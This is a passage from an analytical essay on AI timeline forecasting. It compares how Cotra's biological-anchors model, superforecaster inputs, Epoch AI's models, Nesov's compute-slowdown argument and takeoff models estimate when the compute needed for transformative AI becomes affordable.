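| 10²⁴ (Cotra's maximum) | 79% | 87% | 93% |

Near the median of R, each tenfold increase in A adds almost 14 percentage points to the probability. It adds less farther from the median, where R is less likely to fall. A tenfold error in the ceiling matters as much as a tenfold error in the price.

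Better algorithms can substitute for better chips. If algorithms become a hundred times more efficient while chips stay as they are, the median of R falls to 10³⁰ and the probability that the required compute is affordable rises from 21% to 46%, the same as for a hundredfold gain in price-performance. This assumes that the cut at L also falls, from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the better algorithms could match Grok 4's training run with a hundredth of the compute. Leaving the cut at 5 × 10²⁶ would give 40%, because the calculation would then rule out requirements that nobody has tested with the better algorithms.

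The choice of R affects the probability at least as much as the two limits do. At $300 billion and 10²² FLOP per dollar, the probability is 68%. Moving the median of R down to 10³⁰ raises it to 86%, and moving the median up to 10³⁴ lowers it to 43%.

### Averaging over uncertain limits

Nobody knows which row or column of the table is right. Suppose a forecaster assigns the four prices, from the lowest price-performance to the highest, probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 10%, and assigns the three ceilings 25%, 50% and 25%. Weighting the twelve entries by these probabilities gives a feasibility probability of 54%.

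The forecaster should average the probabilities rather than the inputs, because averages of quantities that span several orders of magnitude mostly reflect the largest values. The average price-performance under these weights is about 10²³ FLOP per dollar, nearly all of it due to the 10% chance of 10²⁴. The average ceiling is about $900 billion. Multiplying these averages gives an A of 9 × 10³⁴ and a probability of 83%, which is very different from the average of the probabilities.

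The weighted average also assumes that the ceiling, the price and R are independent, although a high R may well go with a low ceiling. Let σ_R and σ_A be the standard deviations of the logarithms of R and A, and ρ the correlation between them. What decides affordability is the gap between the two logarithms, and its standard deviation is

√(σ_R² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Rσ_A)

If the median A is 3 × 10³³ and we ignore the cut at L, the probability is 69% when A is known exactly. It falls to 68% if A is uncertain by a factor of ten (σ_A = 1) and independent of R, and to 66% if A is equally uncertain but a high R tends to go with a low A, with a correlation of −0.5. These effects are small because R is much more uncertain than A. They always move the probability towards 50%, so they would raise a probability that started below 50%.

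### Cotra's calculation

In Cotra's 2020 estimates, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and the price of computation then halves every 2.5 years until a dollar buys 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending grows quickly until it reaches 1% of US GDP, which grows by 3% a year.

In one version of Cotra's spreadsheet, spending doubles every two years, and in another it doubles every 2.5 years. The two-year figure was her estimate for 2025 to 2040 only. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the 2.5-year figure covers the whole period from 2025, and Cotra agreed when she reviewed the post that using it that way made sense. Her reasoning does not strongly favour either figure. She thought a developer might spend $100 billion on a final training run in 2040, and to reach that from $1 billion in 2025, spending would have to double every 2.3 years.

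The difference between the two doubling times hardly affects the results. In 2030, affordable compute is 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the faster doubling and 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the slower one. By 2050, spending has reached the ceiling in both cases, so affordable compute is the same.

The table uses the two-year doubling and has spending growth stop abruptly at the ceiling, whereas Cotra made spending level off gradually. The first four columns are reconstructed from her inputs, in 2020 dollars, and the probabilities are hers.

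| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest run | Affordable compute | Probability that R is affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $6 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 8% |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁰ | $510 billion | 2 × 10³² | 46% |
| 2100 | 10²⁴ | $2.2 trillion | 2 × 10³⁶ | 78% |

Her headline results, as Astral Codex Ten gives them, are 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052.

Her biological anchors allow a rough check on the last row. By 2100, the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors are all at least four orders of magnitude below 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and together those anchors have 65% of the weight. Most of the long-horizon anchor's 15% and about half of the evolution anchor's 10% also fall below that figure. The total is a little over 80%, before subtracting the upper tails of the first four anchors.

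The 78% is close to a feasibility probability in the sense used here, because her projection reaches the limits on both hardware and spending before 2100. A dollar buys the maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP from 2078 onwards, and by 2100 spending has been at its ceiling for more than half a century. Of the remaining 22 percentage points, 10 are for her "none of these" case, in which R exceeds even the evolution anchor.

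In 2022 Cotra raised her price-performance figure for 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Her earlier figure used the rental price of an older chip, but big companies paid two to three times less. Developers had also learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. If the maximum stays the same, chips reach it about eight years sooner. The revision raises the probabilities for early years but barely changes the one for 2100.

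### The same model with a tournament's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were "superforecasters", people with very good records of predicting events in general. Some of the questions were close enough to the inputs of Cotra's model that the institute and Rose Hadshar ran it with the participants' answers. They kept Cotra's distribution for R because the tournament had not asked about it.

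The table shows the inputs and results. For every question, the cautious and bold columns use either the low or the high end of the superforecasters' range. Only about 30 superforecasters answered each question.

| | Cotra, 2020 | XPT median | XPT cautious | XPT bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar (Cotra for 2025, XPT for 2024) | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
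| Largest run (Cotra for 2025, XPT for 2024) | $1 billion | $35 million | $10 million | $70 million |
| Years for spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve R | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| R affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| R affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 7% | 32% |
| R affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 31% | 71% |

Most of the gap comes from spending. The median forecasts imply that the largest run in 2050 will cost about $300 million, against more than $500 billion in Cotra's projection, a difference of a factor of 1,700. The price of computation adds only a factor of seven. Cotra had worked backwards from what a company would pay for a transformative model, while many of the forecasters started from current costs and multiplied them by a modest amount. (The largest runs had already cost more than $35 million by 2023.)

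The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, which narrows the gap slightly. But they were forecasting progress in image recognition, and Cotra had deliberately assumed slower progress for TAI than for narrow tasks like this. Lengthening their halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years to allow for this made little difference to the results.

Cotra's inputs give about 12,000 times more compute in 2050 than the superforecasters' inputs, but the probability rises only from 20% to 46%. This is because her distribution for R is so wide that four orders of magnitude cover a small part of it.

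Taken literally, the median inputs imply that the largest run in 2100 will still cost less than $20 billion, about a hundredth of what Cotra's ceiling would allow by then, and that chips will still be improving. The 60% for 2100 is therefore not the probability that the required compute will be affordable when chips stop improving.

The superforecasters thought TAI much less likely than these calculations suggest. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives a 35% chance that R is affordable by then. Together, these numbers imply at most about a one-in-nine chance of TAI by 2070 if R is affordable by then.

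Part of the explanation is that the survey counted AI as transformative only if world output in some year exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has comparably profound effects, so they apparently doubted that even AI of that kind would make output grow so fast. Their comments during the tournament also suggest that they would have rejected some of Cotra's assumptions, above all her distribution for R.

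However, their answers were not entirely consistent. They put the chance of such growth at 3.75% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, which is impossible because any growth by 2070 also counts as growth by 2100. The gap between 3.75% and 35% is too large for this inconsistency to explain, but the exact ratio between those two figures deserves little weight.

### Without better chips

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger on machine learning, objected that Cotra's conclusion depended almost entirely on Moore's law. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, almost any training run eventually becomes affordable, even one that repeats evolution, and the details of the anchors hardly matter. To show this, he tried lower caps on chip progress in her model and recorded the probability that R is affordable by 2100.

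| Total gain in price-performance | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 8.6 million times (Cotra's assumption) | 78% |
| 864 times | 52% |
| None | 34% |

The middle case combines a 144-fold gain from fairly conventional improvements with a further sixfold gain. In the last case, computers stay as they were in 2020, but algorithms still improve.

His numbers support part of his objection. Better chips account for 44 of the 78 percentage points, more than half. But the probability is still large, 34%, if chips never improve again, and it rises gradually as they improve. It rises by about six points per order of magnitude, both from no gain to an 864-fold gain and from there to Cotra's maximum. In the illustrative case above, an order of magnitude near the median added almost 14 points, because that distribution for R is narrower. The end of chip scaling therefore matters most to people who are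 fairly confident they know R.

At the same rate, lowering Cotra's maximum from 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar to 10²¹ or 10²² would reduce her probability of 78% by 13 to 20 percentage points, to roughly 58–65%.

Scott Alexander replied to nostalgebraist on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that he had never entirely understood the objection, since the model also assumes that no meteor hits the Earth and is still useful for estimating when R becomes affordable if those assumptions hold. He also thinks AI is on course to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the limit would not matter much.

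The comparison with a meteor is unconvincing if the question is whether R will ever be affordable, because a meteor strike is unlikely but chips will certainly stop improving at some point. Alexander's reply is stronger for the next decade or two, when chips will probably keep improving whatever their final limit is. He also granted nostalgebraist's more general point that a complicated model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. Nostalgebraist had mentioned algorithmic progress as another such number, and Alexander thinks it was the largest source of error in Cotra's forecast.

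### Single numbers for uncertain inputs

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett also criticised Cotra for combining a distribution for R, on which she spent most of her effort, with single guesses for the price of computation, algorithmic progress and spending. Her final probabilities therefore leave out uncertainty about those three inputs. Barnett expected the range of dates to become much wider if she included it. Astral Codex Ten reports that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, called the model overconfident for the same reason.

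Barnett also thought she had the price of computation falling too fast. He cited an estimate that it had halved only every 3.5 years over the preceding decade, and he gave an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. Using 3.5 years instead of 2.5 in her model reduces affordable compute in 2050 by a factor of seven, which would lower her 46% probability by perhaps five points. The change makes almost no difference to the probability for 2100, because a dollar would still buy 10²⁴ FLOP by 2099.

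His criticism would affect the feasibility probability more if slower progress also meant that progress would end earlier. One commenter on his post pointed out that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. TSMC's newest factory in 2020 cost $17 billion. On those trends, by about 2080 a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year, almost exactly when Cotra's prices reach their limit. Another commenter replied that factories have also become more productive, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. That has been true so far, but a company still has to finance a whole factory, so factory costs must stop growing this fast well before one factory takes up a large part of the economy.

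As another commenter noted, adding uncertainty widens the distribution, which puts more probability on both early and late dates for TAI. The probability of feasibility changes less than Barnett's criticism might suggest, because uncertainty about A adds little to the much larger uncertainty about R. The dates are more sensitive to added uncertainty, because an error in a growth rate compounds every year.

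### Epoch AI's interactive model

Epoch AI built a model in 2023 that treats nearly every input as uncertain. The model draws a random value for each input, projects effective compute (S × P × G) year by year, and checks whether it exceeds R. It repeats this many times. The probability that R is affordable by a given year is the share of draws in which effective compute has exceeded R by then. For example, one draw might have a run costing $100 billion, hardware that provides 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a 10,000-fold gain from better algorithms, and an R of 10³² FLOP. Effective compute is then 10³³ FLOP, so R is affordable in this draw.

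R comes from the Direct Approach, which is based on how hard it is to tell a model's writing from a person's. The limit on spending is a share of world output, with an 80% interval from 0.0137% to 1.46%. Using Epoch AI's figure of $117 trillion for world output in 2023, the interval runs from $16 billion to $1.7 trillion, with a median of about $165 billion. It covers most of the range between the low and high ceilings, whereas Cotra uses a single value.

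Growth slows smoothly as an input approaches its limit, following the formula

limited value = limit × (1 − e^(−unlimited value ÷ limit))

When the unlimited projection is a tenth of the limit, the formula lowers it by only about 5%. When the projection equals the limit, the formula gives 63% of the limit, and when the projection is three times the limit, it gives 95%. Epoch AI applies this formula to spending and to algorithmic progress.

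The price of computation depends on how long owners keep their chips. Epoch AI sets a chip's working life in years at 1.2 ÷ (0.1 + g), where g is the yearly growth in chip speed. At 30% growth, owners replace their chips after three years. If chips stop improving, owners keep them for twelve years, so computation costs a quarter as much in this model.

The results are much higher than Cotra's.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
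|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Epoch AI's model | 57% | 85% | 91% |

The higher results must come from different central values, because using distributions instead of single numbers widens the inputs, which would have pulled a probability such as 78% towards 50%. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms roughly double in efficiency each year, even after an adjustment for slower progress outside image recognition, whereas Cotra assumed gains of 20% to 40%. Epoch AI also expected spending to grow faster and took R from a different method.

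The published code is a better starting point for reproducing the results than the equations in the article. Epoch AI raised its assumption about spending growth in October 2023, but the equations still use the older average of 63% a year. One equation also appears to contain a misprint, because it uses a 250-fold gain from specialised hardware as the minimum, while in the text it is the maximum. Readers could change the inputs on the web page until Epoch AI switched this feature off in March 2024.

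Until January 2024, the charts also rescaled the probabilities to sum to 100% by the end of the century. This assumed that TAI arrives by 2100 and excluded the cases where R stays unaffordable, so the charts gave no information about the feasibility probability. Epoch AI labels the corrected figures as the probability of TAI, but the calculation only tests whether someone could afford the training run. Epoch AI does not present these figures as its overall view.

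### Multiplying a chain of steps

A forecaster can also list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour, and listed ten steps needed for it to arrive by 2043. Each probability in the table is conditional on the steps above it having succeeded.

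| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not prevent it | 90% |
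| War does not prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not prevent it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The two steps most closely related to affordable compute, the running cost and the production of chips and power, have a joint probability of 7.4%. If both were certain, the result would rise from 0.4% to 5.4%, so most readers who find 0.4% too low will also need to disagree with other steps. The method easily produces low numbers. For example, ten steps with a probability of 80% each would give 11%.

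Critics have objected that the steps are correlated. Good algorithms, cheap computation and large factories tend to arrive together, because success with one attracts money to the others. If two steps each have a 50% chance of success and are independent, both succeed 25% of the time, but this rises to 45% if the second is 90% likely whenever the first succeeds.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. Multiplying the probabilities of correlated steps is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and they say theirs are. For example, they assumed that companies would build chip factories and power plants far faster in a world close to AGI than they otherwise expected. The mathematics is correct, but this approach requires people to imagine a very unfamiliar world accurately ten times in a row. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders seem not to have always managed this. They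 assume a 10% risk of a depression over twenty years, the same as the historical rate they started from, even though AI that was about to automate most work would probably have changed the economy a great deal.

A harder problem is that a strong result on one step can make up for a weak result on another. Suppose a developer needs a hundredfold increase in affordable compute, and spending and price-performance each have a 50% chance of growing at least tenfold. If the two are independent, the chance that both do so is 25%. But thirtyfold growth in spending and fourfold growth in price-performance would also be enough. If the logarithms of the two gains are also normally distributed, the chance that their product reaches a hundred is 50%. Comparing R with S × P counts these combinations, which a list of separate thresholds misses.

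The same problem affects the running-cost step. More efficient algorithms would make the fifth step easier to pass by reducing the number of chips and power plants the world needs. Events can also help. A war might lead governments to pay for AI that companies could not afford, but the list includes only the harm a war could do.

Even so, a calculation of R, S and P leaves out some of the ten steps, such as those involving robots and regulation. The 0.4% is also the probability of meeting a demanding definition by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected substantially higher probabilities after that year, so their result is weak evidence about whether the necessary compute will ever be affordable.

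## From affordability to forecast dates

The feasibility probability has no date attached. A forecaster who wants dates needs two further judgements: how soon TAI would arrive if its compute requirement R is affordable at the limits, and how likely TAI is to arrive some other way if R is not. Let p be the feasibility probability, a the chance of TAI by year Y in the cases where R is affordable at the limits, and b the chance in the cases where it isn't. Then

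Pr(TAI by year Y) = p × a + (1 − p) × b

With the illustrative distribution for R, a $300 billion ceiling and a hundredfold gain in price-performance, p was 46%. Suppose the forecaster gives TAI an 80% chance of arriving by 2050 in the feasible cases and a 10% chance in the others. The overall chance of arrival by 2050 is 0.46 × 0.8 + 0.54 × 0.1, or 42%.

Scaling can contribute at most 46 percentage points to the forecast, even if the forecaster is certain that developers will build whatever they can afford. In the other 54% of cases, TAI needs something that the calculation left out, such as a kind of computer that the chip limit excluded or better algorithms than the forecaster assumed. Without such an advance, TAI never arrives. There is little evidence about b, the probability that TAI arrives in these cases, but raising it from 10% to 30% raises the answer from 42% to 53%.

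In the feasible cases, a stays below 100% because the developer must not only pay for a training run but also have data, permission, and enough chips to run the finished model. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that all the AI chips then in the world could have run at most ten million human-equivalent workers, even with software as efficient as the brain. A new chip factory takes about three years to build. Delays like these lower a for early years but don't change p.

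Changing p without also changing a can give the wrong forecast. Suppose a new estimate of the chip limit raises p from 46% to 68%. The extra 22 points are for high values of R, which become affordable only as chips approach the new limit. If that happens after 2050, those cases keep their 10% chance of TAI by 2050, so a falls from 80% to 57% and the overall chance of TAI by 2050 stays at 42%. Leaving a at 80% would wrongly raise it to 58%. Forecasts for the next decade or two therefore depend much more on how fast affordable compute grows than on its eventual limit.

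### Why the yearly chance falls when spending stops growing

The chance that R becomes affordable in a given year is roughly the probability assigned to each order of magnitude of R, times the number of orders of magnitude by which affordable compute grows that year. That probability is 14 percentage points near the median of the illustrative distribution and 6 points in Cotra's model. At an intermediate value of 10 points, a year in which affordable compute grows tenfold adds 10 points to the probability that R is affordable, and a year in which it doubles adds about 3.

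On a logarithmic scale, the contributions of spending and price-performance add up. If spending doubles in a year while price-performance grows by 40%, spending contributes 3 points and price-performance 1.5. Once spending levels off, the yearly gain falls to 1.5 points. When chips stop improving too, affordable computing power grows only as fast as the economy, provided the spending ceiling stays at a fixed share of it. If the economy grows 3% a year, one more point takes about eight years.

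These are points of the original distribution. If 40 of them have already gone by without TAI, 1.5 points is 2.5% of what remains.

A slowdown spreads the same total improvement over more years, so it lowers a but not p, unless it also makes chips stop improving earlier. If it lowered a from 80% to 50% in the example above, the chance of TAI by 2050 would fall from 42% to 28%.

### Nesov's calculation

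Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* quantifies this effect. It compares the computers that developers used, or planned to use, to train the largest models, assuming each run lasts 3.5 months and uses 40% of the chips' peak speed.

| Year | Training system | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Cost of the system | One run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | no estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ |
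| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | The same trend, continued | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

Between 2022 and 2026, speed grows about 160-fold, or by a factor of 3.55 a year. The cost grows by a factor of 2.35 a year, which would take it to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion by 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI has become far more useful by then. If the cost stops growing in 2028, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

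Growth of 3.55 times a year from 2022 to 2028 is a factor of 2,000. At 1.4 times a year, the next factor of 2,000 takes about 22 years, until 2050. At 10 percentage points per order of magnitude, the chance that R has become affordable rises by 5.5 points a year before the slowdown and 1.5 points a year after it. Each factor of 2,000 adds 33 points, so the chance rises as much in the 22 years after 2028 as in the six years before.

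The faster rate has held up so far. According to a June 2026 data insight in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months.

The slower rate depends on a financing limit well below the spending ceilings discussed earlier. With the cost of a $140 billion system spread over its four-year life, a 3.5-month run accounts for only about $10 billion, a third of the low ceiling and a thirtieth of the middle one. Nesov's date is therefore the point at which investors decline to fund the next cluster, and spending could start growing again if revenue caught up. Raising spending from $10 billion to $300 billion per run would add another 15 points, with the timing depending on when the money became available.

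The change is also likely to be gradual. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors facing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars and uncertain returns will wait to see what each generation of models earns before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to plan and complete. Both effects would slow growth in compute before the money ran out.

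Nesov adds that additional compute may help less after 2028. Large models now commonly use only a small part of their network for each token, which reduces the compute needed for training but requires more data. A model that used a thirty-second of its network at a time would need about 1,400 trillion tokens for a 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP run. Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion before 2023, including junk. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, and up to fifteen times with some benefit. They can also train on video or on text that models write. If those substitutes work poorly, a tenfold increase in compute in the 2030s will be worth less than the 10 points assumed here.

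### The replies to Nesov

One commenter thought 22 years was too long, partly because Nvidia's profit margins should shrink once investment grows more slowly. As calculated earlier, removing those margins entirely would shorten the wait by less than three years. Nesov added that if margins fell before 2029, the saving would come during the fast period and increase the contrast with the slower period after it.

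The same commenter split the growth of compute into three physical factors: speed per square millimetre of chip (growing 1.35-fold a year), the area of AI chips that factories produce (1.65-fold), and the share of those chips that goes into the largest run (1.5-fold). Multiplied together, they give 3.3-fold growth a year, close to Nesov's figure. The share cannot keep rising, and growth in production will slow once AI has taken over the spare capacity of existing factories. In the long run, the commenter expected 1.2-fold growth a year from better chips and 1.3-fold from more of them, which combine to 1.56-fold.

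This is faster than 1.4 because factories can keep producing more chips each year even if no buyer's budget grows. Nesov doubted that total production is a good guide to what one company can buy, but accepted that the budget would grow somewhat. The largest technology companies of 2025 could each spend three to four times as much a year as the biggest projects of the dot-com boom, after inflation. Growth on that scale would allow an $840 billion training system by 2050, in 2025 dollars, and bring the second factor of 2,000 forward to about 2045. Both then agreed on roughly 1.55 times a year, which gives 1.9 points a year instead of 1.5.

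Growth may be uneven around that average. Nesov expects that if AI disappoints, many AI companies will fail in the early 2030s, and investment will then grow again from a lower level.

Another commenter expected a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use a much larger computer and researchers can keep finding improvements with the machines they have. The same commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall by half.

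The most serious objection to relying on the 1.4 figure was that chip research also depends on growing sales. Nesov granted that if price-performance stalled too, the slowdown would be worse than calculated.

### Whether algorithms slow down too

The calculation so far leaves out better algorithms, which lower R while affordable compute grows. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, R falls by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, nearly as fast as affordable compute grows before the slowdown. How fast algorithms improve after the slowdown matters more than the difference between 1.4 and 1.55.

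| Assumption about algorithms | Points a year before the slowdown | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Efficiency triples every year throughout | 10 | 6 |
| Progress slows in proportion to compute | 10 | 2.7 |

In the last row, compute growth and algorithmic progress both fall to 27% of their earlier rates on a logarithmic scale, which leaves algorithmic progress at a factor of about 1.3 a year.

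Which row is right depends on where better algorithms come from. Epoch AI lists three possibilities: researchers may have theoretical insights usable straight away, they may have insights that pay off only on a large enough computer, or they may need a lot of compute to test the many changes that could work. Only the first kind of progress would continue unaffected if chips stopped improving. As mentioned earlier, algorithms and hardware contributed roughly equally to chess engines and mathematical software, which would be an odd coincidence if insight alone drove the algorithms. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that it does not.

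*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the gains in language models' training efficiency depend on scale. Efficiency improved by a factor in the tens of thousands for developers who kept moving to the largest training runs, and by far less for those who trained small models. If so, developers with a fixed amount of compute would struggle both to use new improvements and to discover them.

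*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme version of this. Suppose capability is training compute, T, multiplied by the gain from algorithms, but the gain counts only up to the size of T. If T is fixed, capability cannot exceed T², however good the algorithms become.

The same paper also suggests that if compute stopped growing, progress might slow less than the historical pattern implies. Developers knew they would have a much larger computer every year or two, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best on large computers. Without that growth, they would have reason to look for ways to make better use of small runs, as academic researchers already do.

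A direct test would measure how much models have improved at several fixed compute budgets. The gains should be the same at each budget if algorithms help equally at every scale, and should grow with the budget if they help mainly at large scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this comparison but leaves it for future work.

Until somebody does it, 6 points a year seems reasonable for the first two or three years of a slowdown, when researchers will still have unused ideas, and closer to 2.7 for the decades after. Tripling every year for a decade would improve efficiency by 4.8 orders of magnitude, and the median estimate from Epoch AI's staff was that only five remain in total. Tripling every year through a twenty-year slowdown would require a much higher limit.

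### A slowdown measured in tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) takes the proportional case and calculates how late particular abilities would arrive. It measures ability by "time horizon", a metric for software work developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that take skilled people an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months.

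Their model has two equations, in which growth means growth on a logarithmic scale:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

Here γ is how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The second equation describes a steady state, which algorithmic progress would approach within months at current growth rates. If a developer increases training compute and experimental compute at the same rate, the horizon's growth in the first equation is proportional to that rate, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

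Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. With those values, multiplying both kinds of compute by ten lengthens the time horizon nearly eightfold. This agrees with OpenAI's record, in which compute and time horizons grew at almost the same rate.

The proportional result assumes that experiments are the only input limiting research, so that adding more researchers, human or AI, would not speed it up. It also assumes that training and experiments keep their shares of the compute, and that the horizon keeps responding to compute as strongly as it did up to 2025.

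They could check the last assumption only in a limited way. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, developers trained models of different sizes with the same methods, so differences within a family mostly reflect compute. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups, and for 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data. The largest models did slightly worse than a straight line predicts. In addition, most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, because METR had not tested the models.

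For the forecast, they estimated OpenAI's past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, guessing which chips it had used and how efficiently. They took future spending from OpenAI's own projections to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025, and extended the final year's growth rate beyond that. In the forecast, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

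AI would complete half of all one-month software tasks in 2029 on the old trend, and in 2033 with the slowdown. The slowdown would delay success on 80% of these tasks by seven years.

Later milestones are delayed more because the slower rate affects only progress after 2028. If the growth rate halves then, a milestone that was one year away takes two years, and one that was seven years away takes fourteen. An 80% success rate comes later than a 50% rate for tasks of the same length, so more of the progress toward it happens in the slow period.

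Whitfill and colleagues tested two changes to the model. Adding human researchers as a second input makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute still reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. Allowing the benefit of compute to diminish matters much more, raising the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven. There are hints of this diminishing benefit in the results for the largest models in the test.

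The exact dates are less certain than the pattern. OpenAI's spending plans have changed several times, and Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative. The seven-month doubling time is also out of date. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast from the group behind AI 2027, gives a recent doubling time of about four months. If that pace continues until 2028, AI will pass more of the milestones before compute growth slows, and the delays will be shorter.

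The faster doubling is also a problem for the theory, which derives proportionality from steady growth in both compute and time horizons. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project has a plausible explanation. From 2024, companies rapidly increased the compute they spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They can't keep that pace up once reinforcement learning takes up most of their training compute, so the acceleration may not last.

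Whitfill and colleagues also assume there will be no "software-only singularity", their term for a loop in which AI improves its own software without more compute, and each improvement makes the next one easier. In their model, a million automated researchers would add nothing, because they would all be waiting to use the same computers. They say their forecast holds only until such a loop begins, if it ever does.

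### If AI speeds up research first

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model for Open Philanthropy drops this assumption. It estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Davidson's best guess is that this would require four more orders of magnitude of effective compute.

At the rates in the table above, crossing that gap takes about four years before a slowdown. After a slowdown, it takes more than six years if algorithms keep tripling in efficiency and nearly fifteen if their progress slows in proportion. But these figures assume that AI doesn't help close the gap. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe several ways it would. AI that automates more tasks is worth more, which attracts investment in the next model. It also speeds up the research that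 makes chips cheaper.

In Davidson's model, spending and price-performance respond to what AI can already do, whereas Nesov holds spending flat and bases the rate of price-performance improvement on history. Epoch AI reports that, under the default settings, Davidson's model predicts AI will be able to do every task by about 2040, or by 2053 without the effects of partial automation. With newer data, the model gives earlier dates. *GATE* includes a similar loop between AI, economic growth and investment.

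In a model of this kind, the same limit on spending could delay TAI by decades or by a few years, depending on when it takes effect. If money runs short while AI can do only a few per cent of tasks, people have to make the remaining progress at the slower rate. If it runs short when AI already does a third of the research on chips and algorithms, the extra research makes up for some of the lost growth in spending.

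The AI Futures Project's model takes as input a projection of the leading company's compute and staff, and the growth of both slows as chips, investment, recruits and energy become scarcer. In the model, AI can speed up software research, but it can't make chips cheaper or raise investment, because automated chip research and the wider economy are left out. Only better software can therefore offset a slowdown in compute.

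The slowdown modestly delays the date when AI can replace a company's programmers. The group's previous model put a "superhuman coder" in January 2027, and the new one, with median settings, puts it in December 2031. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about one of those five years. Another year comes from including the compute that experiments need, which the old model ignored. Most of the remaining delay comes from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the programming.

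Compute matters more once AI does all the programming. The model assumes that progress then depends increasingly on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. With median settings, improvements in taste alone could not keep research accelerating, because each doubling of AI's effect on the speed of research takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

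If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 26 years when each takes 20% longer than the one before, but just over three years when each takes 30% less time. So in some simulations superintelligence arrives a few months after research is fully automated, while in others progress stalls until the developer gets more compute. In those cases, it matters a great deal whether compute grows by a factor of 3.55 or 1.4 a year.

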